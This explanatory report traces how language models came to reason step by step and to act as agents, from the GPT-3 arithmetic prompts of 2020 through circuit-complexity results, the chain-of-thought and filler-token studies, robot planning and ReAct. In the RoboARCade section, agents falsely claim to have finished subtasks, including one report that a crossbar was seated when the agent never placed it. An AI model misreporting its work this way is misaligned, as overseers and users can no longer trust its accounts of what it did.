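# Inner monologue and AutoGPT-style loops: how language models are made to act as agents

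## What is meant by an inner monologue, and by an agent?

A language model is a computer program that receives text and produces words that are likely to follow it. Since 2020, users and engineers have found two ways to get more than a plain continuation from a model. They can have it write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called inner monologue or chain of thought. They can also put the model inside a second, ordinary program that calls it repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes and shows it the results. AutoGPT, a script released in 2023, made the second method famous, and the coding and research agents of 2026 combine the two.

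### What a language model does

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020 and which the early experiments used, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. This is written p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t. A sampling routine then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

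A language model gives nearly all the probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". After "4,718 × 3,926 =", it may spread the probability over many digits, but the sampling routine still has to pick one. A setting called temperature controls how often the routine picks a less likely token. People tend to set it high for writing fiction and low for arithmetic.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Training ends before the public can use the model, and ordinary use does not change the weights. A model often does better after a user corrects it, but the correction changes only the text that the model reads. A new session uses the same weights and does not include the correction.

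Everything a user wants to tell the model therefore has to go into the prompt, the text the model receives at the start of a call. The prompt and the continuation must together fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read in one call. GPT-3's window held about two thousand tokens. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, gave the model only about the last thousand tokens of a story, so older text could affect the next line only if the game inserted it again. Later models have far larger windows, but these are still limited.

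GPT-3, as OpenAI released it in 2020, was a base model, meaning it had been pretrained on text and given no further training. Base models do not reliably answer questions. Users of the earlier GPT-2 found they could get a summary of an article by typing "TL;DR:" underneath it, because on the web a summary tends to follow those letters. A question on its own, such as how many eyes a horse has, might be followed by an answer or by a knock-knock joke. To prompt a base model, users wrote the beginning of a document in which the text they wanted would naturally come next.

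An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests paired with good responses, and usually also on human judgements of which response is better. A plain request is normally enough to get such a model to do a task. ChatGPT brought these models to the general public at the end of 2022.

Reasoning models came later, and developers make them mostly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the kind of text that earned high scores. The trained model writes a long chain of thought before its answer without being prompted to. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that these models are more accurate on reasoning tasks than ordinary language models, but she doubted that the text always matches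 what goes on inside the model.

Instruction-tuned and reasoning models overlap more than their names suggest. In *NN Inner Monologue* (2021, with later additions), the essayist Gwern Branwen describes training on written-out reasoning as standard practice by 2023, before any company sold a "reasoning model" under that name.

### Inner monologue

An inner monologue is text that a model writes for its own later use, before or between its answers and actions. A chain of thought is an inner monologue that works through a problem in steps before the answer. Much inner monologue is chain of thought, but the term also covers a to-do list that an agent writes for itself between two commands, or a note on why the last command failed. The words "monologue" and "thought" are metaphors here for the model producing tokens that become part of the input for every later token.

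Gwern defines the term more narrowly, as a family of prompting tricks that make a model solve a problem step by step in words. This definition fits less well now that developers train models to produce such text without such prompts, which used to be the usual way to get it.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that the model failed at most simple multiplication. In July 2020 early users, some working directly with GPT-3 and others playing AI Dungeon, noticed that the failure depended on how they asked. If they set up a fictional dialogue and had a character work through the sum one step at a time, the model could often reach the right answer. OpenAI had not predicted this effect when it released GPT-3. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a long annotated list of writings on the subject, includes a thread from the message board 4chan in which users got Holo, a wolf goddess from an anime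 series, to do arithmetic. A screenshot from the same board shows arithmetic in a scenario built around Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*.

Gwern speculates that the cartoon wolf helped with multiplication because a patient dialogue is one of the places where people write out their steps. They rarely do so in ordinary writing, he suggests, so a model that imitates ordinary writing goes straight to the answer. The fiction itself probably mattered little beyond that, since later prompts got the steps without it, using a plain instruction such as "let's think step by step".

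*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* (Andresen, 2026) dates the 4chan posts to late 2020, but July is the safer date because the directory lists two posts by a user called kleptid from 17 July 2020. One of them is about teaching GPT-3 to run through candidate answers and check each in turn.

It is harder to say how much the model contributed to these early sessions than when they took place. The forum post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes one of the more carefully documented attempts. Its author wanted the model to sum a list of numbers recursively, by adding the first number to the sum of the rest. In a first AI Dungeon session, the author asked how to do this and kept prompting until the model had explained both steps properly. The author then opened one session to return the first item of the list and another to keep a running total. The model got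 simple additions right but often got large ones wrong, and a complete run needed two fresh samples where the model had given no usable answer.

A reader who pasted the opening question into his own game did not get a similar result. The model unhelpfully told him that he could use a function called recursive_sum(). The post's author replied that the reader had given up too early and should have kept explaining. Another commenter warned that the demonstrations most likely to spread would be those in which it is hardest to see how much work the human does through the prompt, though the commenter thought there was only a little of that here. The human's contribution seems larger than that, because the author picked the procedure, judged which replies counted as answers, and coordinated the two sessions, while the model did the individual small steps.

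AI Dungeon was also a poor way to test GPT-3, because its developer, Latitude, had further trained the game's version on adventure stories, and the first reply to a custom prompt came from the much weaker GPT-2. But users with direct access to GPT-3 saw the same improvement.

Academic researchers soon followed and named the technique. Andresen credits "scratchpad" to Nye and colleagues in 2021 and "chain of thought", which became the usual name, to Wei and colleagues in 2022. According to Gwern, the open research group EleutherAI had independently rediscovered the trick before either group. The phrase "internal monologue" also predates the academic names. The directory records that in 2020 a user called blixt recommended having GPT-3 add one in parentheses.

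In 2017, Ling and colleagues had already published a system that learned to solve algebra word problems by writing out its working along with the answer. They had to train their model to do this. Without changing any weights, the players of 2020 showed that a suitable prompt could bring out the same behaviour in a model that nobody had built for arithmetic.

### Agents

In this report, an agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting, observing the result and adjusting what it does next. The term has no agreed definition, but most proposed definitions include goal-directed behaviour, tool use, the power to change something outside the system, and the ability to continue for several steps without supervision. Milind Tambe of Harvard has remarked that the term's meaning was already unclear when software agents spread in the 1990s.

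The working definition requires neither desires nor understanding. A thermostat arguably meets it, because it has a target temperature, switches the heating on, measures the room and switches the heating off again. Some philosophers and researchers would require much more for real agency. But the definition is useful because even this minimal standard excludes a single call to a language model.

Suppose someone asks a model to find out why a program crashes and to fix it. The model can write a reasonable first step, such as a command that runs the program and displays the error, but the command does nothing until a computer executes it. If the model keeps generating text, it may well write the error message too, because error messages often follow such commands in the documents it learned from. That message would be made up, and the model would still have no information from the actual program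 to help it adjust its approach. Once the call ends, the model retains neither the goal nor the attempt, so the next call starts only from the text in the next prompt.

A person can fill these gaps by hand. Programmers who used ChatGPT in its first months would copy its code, run it, paste any error back into the chat and ask again. Together, the programmer and the model met the definition of an agent, though the programmer did all of the acting and observing. In the list-summing experiment, the human similarly passed information between two sessions that shared no memory.

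An inner monologue gives the model something like deliberation. Before committing to an answer, the model can compare possible moves, break a goal into parts and keep an intermediate result in view. This is already a small loop, since each token the model writes becomes input for the next, but the loop feeds back only the model's own text. A monologue about the crashing program, however long, cannot contain the real error message unless someone or something puts it there.

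A script can make a language model act as an agent. Engineers call this script a scaffold, or sometimes a harness or wrapper. It builds the model's prompts, runs its commands and stores its memory. The language model that the script calls, whether base, instruction-tuned or reasoning, is the underlying model. In each round, the scaffold assembles a prompt from the goal and a record of what has happened so far, calls the model, extracts the command from the model's text, executes it, and adds the output to the record. This repeated cycle is the agent loop. It gives the system persistence, because the record carries over from one call to the next even though the model's weights never change. It also lets the system act, because the commands run on a real machine.

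The two additions can be used separately. A model can write a long chain of thought about an exam question without a script, and a script can loop a model that writes only commands. Builders have nearly always used them together, so it is difficult to tell how much of an agent's success comes from the written reasoning, the results the script feeds back, and the underlying model.

### From 2020 to 2026

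- **2020.** OpenAI announces GPT-3 in May. In July users lead it through arithmetic by means of fictional dialogues.
- **2021.** Nye and colleagues publish their work on scratchpads.
- **2022.** Wei and colleagues introduce the name chain of thought. Later in the year Yao and colleagues present ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written thoughts and actions, and Huang and colleagues use the phrase "inner monologue" for robots that plan in language.
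- **2023.** AutoGPT and similar scripts put GPT-4 in a loop. OpenAI adds function calling, a standard format in which a model can request the use of a tool.
- **2024.** OpenAI releases o1, which turns the trained chain of thought into a commercial product. Anthropic introduces the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data.
- **2025.** The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes R1, a reasoning model, together with an account of the reinforcement learning behind it.
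- **2026.** Nicholas Carlini sets a team of Claude agents to build a C compiler and, by his own description in the directory's listing, mostly walks away. In September Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) passes on a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual sequential reasoning.

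## Why does writing out steps help a model?

In 2020, the players saw that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic when it wrote out its working, but they could only guess why. The best-supported explanation is based on how these models compute.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer updates the vector at every position. In each layer, an operation called attention first brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions. A small feed-forward network then computes new values from the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call one run through the stack a forward pass.

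A model has the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, but it can build only on the results of the layers below it. If every operation in a calculation depends on the one before, a long enough calculation needs more layers than the model has. Writing out steps gets around this limit because each token the model produces becomes input to the next pass, which goes through all the layers again. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe this as a gain in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution.

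Written tokens also serve as working memory. The vectors from earlier positions remain available, but only to layers above the one that produced them, so layer 10 can't use a result that first appears in layer 40, even at later positions. If the model writes the result down, the result re-enters at the first layer, and every layer can use it. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this to scratch paper, which lets a person do a long multiplication without remembering each partial result.

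### A multiplication, at once and in steps

The product of 47 and 36 is 1692. If a model has to answer at once, writing one digit at a time, a rough estimate is enough to get the leading 1. The 6 that follows requires something close to the exact product, because rounding 47 up to 50 gives 1800. The model does not have to use long multiplication, but whatever method it uses has to fit into the layers of a single pass, and any partial products exist only as patterns in the vectors.

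If the model writes out its working, each line asks for much less.

| Text the model writes | What it has to work out | What it can read in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 47 × 30 = 1410 | 47 × 3, then a zero on the end | 47 and 36 |
| 47 × 6 = 282 | 47 × 6 | 47 and 36 |
| 1410 + 282 = 1692 | four columns of addition, none with a carry | 1410 and 282 |

By the third line, the model only has to copy two numbers from the text and add them column by column. If 47 × 30 is too hard to do in one step, the model can split it again, into 40 × 30 and 7 × 30. Large models may well get a product this small right without writing out the steps, but numbers with more digits produce more partial results.

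### What one pass can compute

Theorists have studied the limits of a single pass by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit here is a network of simple gates such as AND and OR, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A transformer with a fixed number of layers behaves like a shallow circuit, however long its input is.

The exact result comes from earlier work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, which their 2023 paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, builds on. The result assumes a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and internal numbers with at most O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, each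 taking any number of inputs. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Constant depth means the depth does not grow with the input, and polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Roughly, a large crowd of workers could finish any of these problems in a fixed number of rounds.

Some simple-looking tasks probably fall outside this class. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of rearrangements. A person would update the order of the cups after each rearrangement. Most theorists believe that TC0 circuits cannot give the final order for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. This is equivalent to assuming that TC0 differs from NC1, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits that have two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of n.

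On the same assumption, Feng and colleagues proved that a single pass cannot solve two standard school exercises in general, evaluating a long arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a system of linear equations. They used whole numbers modulo a prime, which avoids fractions. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the width of the vectors, no such transformer can solve the task at some problem size.

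The multiplication above is not an example of this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that multiplying two numbers lies within TC0. The theorems therefore do not rule out a transformer that multiplies numbers of any length in one pass. Written steps can still help, because a trained model has a particular number of layers and may never have learned a method that fits into them.

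### What written steps add

Feng and colleagues also showed that small transformers can solve both exercises if they write out the steps. Five layers are enough for the arithmetic expressions and four for the equations, and the vectors do not have to be wider for larger problems.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of steps it writes.

| Written steps, for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
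|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, such as the five-cup task, and at most the context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their general result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

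where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. The left side means that the transformer can do anything a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can do in about t(n) steps. The right side means that it can do no more than a Turing machine with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. A second upper bound, on running time, is what pins the polynomial case to P.

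In the proof of the left side, the transformer simulates the Turing machine one move per token. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To read a given spot on the tape, the transformer uses attention to look up the most recent token that records a write there. Because the tokens together record every change to the tape, the transformer never has to store the whole tape in one vector.

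Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion under stricter assumptions. They gave the internal numbers a constant number of bits, which is closer to real hardware, and rounded after every addition. Without written steps, such a transformer stays within AC0, a smaller class that lacks MAJORITY gates, so it cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, it can simulate any circuit of T gates by computing one gate per step and writing down its value. Polynomially many steps give the class P/poly, which is larger than P because they allow a different transformer for each input length.

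A short chain adds little under these assumptions. If the model writes only about log n tokens, there are polynomially many texts it could write, and a shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel. The advantage comes from chains long enough that there are too many possible texts to check at once.

These results have held up. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of the theory, can still place essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. With a chain of thought of unlimited length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

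### A proof does not train a model

The theorems about what transformers can do prove only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the weights themselves, for a slightly idealised transformer with simplified attention and a modified normalisation step. Training instead starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to improve predictions. It may settle on a shortcut that works on most of the training data but fails elsewhere. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their positive results do not directly imply that a model can learn to use its steps well. The proven limits still apply to trained models, because they hold for every choice of weights.

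Experiments on small models suggest that training can find such solutions if the data contains the right intermediate steps. Li and colleagues trained transformers on a version of the five-cup task. Some models learned to write the order after every rearrangement. Others received the same intermediate orders as extra training targets but could not read them back as input. Only the models that wrote out the steps solved the task well. The rest mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. The comparison separates the effect of reading the steps back from the effect of having more information during training.

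Feng and colleagues found a similar gap on four tasks. Transformers that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on enough worked solutions learned the tasks and handled inputs longer than any in training. In both studies, though, the researchers supplied a correct procedure for the task. A general language model has to learn procedures from whatever people have written, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

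### The prompting experiments of 2022

The first large tests on general models came before most of this theory. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight example problems, each with a few sentences of reasoning before the answer, and put them in the prompt. The comparison prompt gave examples with answers but no reasoning. They tested GPT-3, Codex and three Google model families (LaMDA, PaLM and UL2) without changing any weights.

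Worked examples helped more on complicated mathematical word problems than on simple ones. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school-level problems, the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters (weights), solved 17.9% with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones, according to a table in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). On one-step problems, worked examples made little difference or lowered accuracy.

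The effect also depended on model size. Wei and colleagues found no gain in models below roughly 100 billion parameters. These models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and sometimes did worse than when they answered directly. That threshold applies to prompting the models of 2022, but Feng and colleagues trained far smaller transformers on worked solutions, and those models could use written steps.

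Wei and colleagues then checked some of LaMDA's reasoning by hand. Of 50 correct answers, 48 came with correct reasoning and two were correct by chance. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had reasoning that was almost right, except for a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

They also tested which part of the method mattered. Asking for only an equation before the answer helped on problems of one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, where much of the difficulty is turning the story into an equation. When the model gave its answer before its reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. This is expected, because the model can use a written step only for tokens that come after it.

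Kojima and colleagues showed that the worked examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then called it again with that reasoning in the prompt to extract the answer. With text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems. Prompts with eight worked examples still did better, at 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith.

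The wording of the added phrase greatly affected accuracy on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly below the result with no added phrase. An instruction to think step by step but reach an incorrect answer gave 18.7%.

Some of the other gains in this study depend on the phrase used to ask for the final answer. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that need several facts, accuracy rose from 12.7% without reasoning to 54.8% with it. With a different closing phrase, the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it, so the first gain seems to reflect answer format more than reasoning. The same change of phrase had little effect on the GSM8K result, which was then 12.5% without reasoning and 40.5% with it.

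### Where the gains lie

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reviewed published comparisons and ran new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The results confirmed that chain of thought helps substantially on mathematics and formal logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy was almost the same with and without it unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. This fits the account above, since a long calculation has many steps that depend on earlier ones, while a question about a historical date may have none.

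The same study found that much of the gain came from carrying out symbolic operations more reliably, and that a dedicated solver program did this even better. So for pure calculation, the model often does better to write down the problem and hand it to a program.

Writing out steps can make answers worse on questions of judgement. Kojima and colleagues saw accuracy on CommonsenseQA fall from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the model had picked when it answered directly. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with people's. Adding "Let's think step by step" did not reliably produce reasoning before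 the rating. A firmer instruction did, but GPT-4 then matched people less well than without it. The second result covers one task and one model, so it does not show a general decline.

The instruction makes less difference now that developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought by default. Kojima and colleagues could measure a large effect because their model usually wrote no steps unless they asked. If a model writes steps with or without the instruction, comparing the two prompts doesn't show the effect of writing steps. To get a direct answer, researchers may have to prevent the reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes doing this with the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 by filling in an empty thinking section before the model could write one.

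### Dots instead of words

Writing out steps gives a model more forward passes and intermediate results to read. Researchers can separate these two effects by replacing the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had models write one dot for each character in the equation that a problem required, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning.

Dots can help in the right conditions, however. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters on the 3SUM puzzle. The model is given a list of items, each made of several digits, and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, counting modulo 10. With 12 items of three digits each, the model reached 66% accuracy when it answered at once, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. With dots between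 the question and the answer, it reached 100%, even though the model without dots had five times as many passes through the training data.

The dots carry no information, but each one adds a position at which the layers can compute. In the intended solution, different positions add up different pairs of items, and later layers check whether a third item completes a sum. To test whether the model did useful computation at those positions, Pfau and colleagues froze all but its final attention layer and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots.

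Filler tokens let the model do more work in parallel, but they don't add serial depth. The dots are all known in advance, so none of them can carry an intermediate result back to the bottom of the stack. A transformer with polynomially many filler tokens therefore stays within TC0 and, if the usual assumption holds, could not use them to track the five cups through a long list of rearrangements. Written reasoning can track them because each token may depend on the result before it.

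It was also hard to train the models to use filler. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on sequences with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71% on a slightly longer version of the puzzle. The model succeeded after training on a mixture of dots and written solutions that split the puzzle into independent pairs. It did not learn to use the dots from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. This illustrates the gap between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. Pfau and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle 3SUM with up to 10,000 items, but their larger model failed at 12 items when it had to answer at once.

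When Pfau and colleagues wrote, tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found that filler didn't help on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, but it has since helped some newer models. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an openly available Chinese model, from 61% to 70% on a two-stage task of finding a letter's position. On a task that required recalling two facts and adding them, 50 dots raised accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%. Putting the filler before the question, instead of between the question and the answer, had no effect.

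So extra computation accounts for part of the benefit in some models. The gains from filler are much smaller than those from written reasoning on GSM8K, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. The filler results also show that a model can do relevant work that doesn't appear in its visible text, which bears on whether a written chain of thought is faithful.

### What steps cannot supply

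Writing out steps can help a model apply stored knowledge to a question. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The written steps are that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, that this is less than the density of water, and that the pear would therefore float. A model might have the pear's density in its weights and still fail to connect it with the question in a single pass, but the comparison is easy once the number is in the text.

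*Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites work by Madaan and colleagues that attributes part of the benefit to this kind of retrieval. The test that placed the reasoning after the answer is consistent with this idea, because a fact written after the answer cannot help produce that answer.

If a model never learned the density of a pear, writing out steps won't help it retrieve that number, and it will probably write a plausible one instead. Later passes will use the guess just as they would use a correct number. Adding more steps does not fix this, and each one is another chance to make an error. Writing steps also doesn't guarantee that the model will search through the alternatives. The same paper cites a study by Saparov and He, which found that models struggle to explore several lines of reasoning and tend to follow one.

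Some information cannot be in the weights, such as an event after training ended or the current contents of a private file. It has to come from outside the model, as the error message from the crashing program does.

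## Do a model's own thoughts help it act, or is it the feedback?

Robots offer a good test of what outside information adds, because their actions often fail for reasons a language model cannot foresee, such as a gripper slipping or someone moving a cup. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) connected language models to a simulated arm, a real arm and a mobile kitchen robot, and told the models in words how each action had turned out.

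The language model served only as a planner. Given an instruction such as putting blocks into bowls of the same colour, it picked the next skill from a library of short movements the robot could already make. The robot carried out the skill, the scaffold added a report to the prompt, and the model picked again. The paper's title is slightly misleading, since much of the "monologue" is text other programs or people insert.

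The reports took three forms. Success detection indicates whether the last skill worked. Passive scene description lists the objects in view, or the parts of the goal already achieved, without a request from the planner. In active scene description, the planner asks a question about the scene or the user's wishes, and in these experiments a person answered it.

In the simulation, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 planned the actions of a robot arm that moved blocks and bowls on a tabletop. Huang and colleagues added random noise to the camera image and the movements so that some actions would fail. They ran 50 episodes of each task. The table gives success rates for five of the eight tasks.

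| Task | Told which objects are present | Also told whether the last action worked | Told the objects and the progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put blocks in matching bowls | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Put blocks in mismatched bowls | 62% | 76% | 86% |
| Stack all the blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Put all the blocks in one named bowl | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Put all the blocks on one side or corner | 30% | 28% | 30% |

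The last column, including the rises from 56% to 82% and from 4% to 26%, shows the combined effect of progress reports and written reasoning. In that version the planner also wrote a chain of thought, because Huang and colleagues found that this kept its account of the goal more consistent with what it had achieved. Success reports without the added reasoning gave smaller gains, and on two tasks the score fell, though a difference of two points is only one episode in 50. Averaged over all eight tasks, the three versions reached 38%, 43% and 51%.

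The same experiment included CLIPort, a control system trained directly on the instructions, with no language planner. It put all the blocks into a named bowl in 32% of episodes when it simply ran for 15 steps. It succeeded in 94% when an oracle, a program that could read the true state of the simulation, signaled that the task was complete. So a reliable signal to stop can greatly help even a system that writes no thoughts. But CLIPort scored 0% on the four tasks outside its training, with or without the oracle, while the language planner had some success on most of them.

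Feedback made a larger difference on the real arm, which had to finish a stack of three blocks and sort objects into groups. When the system listed the visible objects only once, at the start, it succeeded in 20% of runs. The initial list often missed objects hidden behind others, so the plan left them out. Updating the list after every step raised success to 45%, and success reports alone raised it to 40%. The two together raised it to 90%, although each task was run only ten times.

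The kitchen experiments used SayCan for comparison. It also uses a language model to choose skills, and weighs each choice by an estimate of whether the robot can carry it out, but it gives the model no feedback afterwards. SayCan succeeded in 30.8% of trials, compared with 48.7% for the version with success reports and 60.4% for the version that also had object labels. The difference was greatest when people deliberately made skills fail. In those trials, SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks because it couldn't detect that it needed to try again, while both versions with feedback completed 44.4%. A person supplied the object labels, so the system that achieved 60.4% was not fully automatic.

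Feedback from people could also change the plan itself. The planner was asked to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, and it first chose a purple block that the experimenters had made too heavy to lift. After a hint that the block was too heavy, it proposed finding a lighter one and finished the task.

### Robot control in 2026

Language models have since taken over more of the robot's work. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that look at camera images and directly command the gripper's position, without a library of ready-made skills. Each agent made five attempts at each of 22 simulated tasks, such as assembling parts, packing tools and setting up laboratory equipment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 49.8% of the subtasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 43.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14.0%.

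Other benchmarks give very different figures. Sharma and colleagues cite 22.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a suite called RoboDojo and 96.7% for an agent on three easier tasks, but these studies used different tasks and interfaces. None of these numbers measures how well the agents would do on a physical robot.

The agents in RoboARCade benefited from trying again. Astra had completed 34% of subtasks after one try, 43% after two and 50% after five or more. Few failures came from misreading the scene. More often, an agent chose a poor way to grasp or push an object, or chose a good way but missed by a few millimetres. After a miss, the agent could sometimes measure the error in the next image and correct it.

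However, the agents could not see the grader's verdicts and had to judge from the images whether a subtask was complete. They wrongly claimed success on 24% (Astra) to 39% (Claude Opus 5) of the subtasks they attempted. In one run, Astra reported that a crossbar was seated over its peg and stable, although it had never put the part in place. The 2022 planner did not have to judge success from images, because it received "success" or "failure" as feedback.

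### Thoughts between the actions

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argued that the robots' monologue contained little real thinking, since it covered only the state of the scene and what remained to be done. Their method, named for "reasoning" and "acting", lets the model write free text between actions.

They describe the method as an enlarged set of actions. At step t, the agent has a context c_t, which contains all its observations and actions so far, and the model chooses an action a_t with probability π(a_t | c_t). Let A be the set of actions that the environment accepts, such as searching Wikipedia. ReAct adds L, the set of all possible pieces of text, so that the agent now chooses from

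Â = A ∪ L

If the model chooses an element of L, it writes a thought, â_t. The thought doesn't change the environment or produce an observation. It is added to the context, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t), and the model reads it before choosing the next action.

To teach the model the format, Yao and colleagues put a few human-written examples in the prompt. One answers a question about the elevation of the area that the eastern part of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into. A shortened version follows.

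| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area first, then its elevation | Search for "Colorado orogeny" | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| This doesn't mention the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" on that page | It extends into the High Plains |
| The elevation of the High Plains is needed | Search for "High Plains" | The name has two meanings |
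| The region in the United States is the right one | Search for "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| This answers the question | Finish with that range | |

The observations supply the facts, and the thoughts connect each one to the question and settle what to search for next.

Yao and colleagues compared this format with prompts that contained only reasoning or only actions, using the largest PaLM model. Their tests drew on four benchmarks. HotpotQA consists of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and FEVER consists of claims to check against Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent moves around and uses household objects. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description.

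| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 29.4% | 56.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Acting alone | 25.7% | 58.9% | 45% | 30.1% |
| Both (ReAct) | 27.4% | 60.9% | 71% | 40.0% |

The last two rows compare agents with and without thoughts when both can act and see the results. Thoughts add about two points on the question-answering tasks, but 26 points in ALFWorld and ten in WebShop. A game in ALFWorld can take more than 50 steps, and without thoughts the agent often failed to split the goal into smaller ones or lost track of where things were. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts, but even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, did better than the best prompt without thoughts.

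Giving the model access to Wikipedia as it reasoned had mixed results, as the first and last rows show. ReAct did better than reasoning alone on FEVER but slightly worse on HotpotQA. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA attempts. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, the search returned nothing useful.

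The best results came from using either ReAct or chain-of-thought reasoning as a fallback for the other. On HotpotQA, the best system tried ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, took the majority answer from 21 separate chains of thought. It scored 35.1%. On FEVER, starting with the chains of thought and searching only when they disagreed worked better, scoring 64.6%.

Yao and colleagues also ran a test that they describe as comparing internal reasoning with external feedback. They restricted the agent's thoughts in ALFWorld to the kind they saw in the robot study, the current goal and subgoal, and the best score fell from 71% to 53%. The restricted agent could not write down that a subgoal was finished or reason about where a household object was likely to be. Both versions received the same observations from the game, so the test shows that some thoughts are more useful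 than others but does not measure the value of feedback.

### Are the examples doing the work?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that the thoughts explain ReAct's success. They returned to ALFWorld with newer models and changed only the two worked examples in the prompt. A model tends to imitate its examples, so changing the thoughts in them is likely to change the thoughts it writes. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the other two models played 60.

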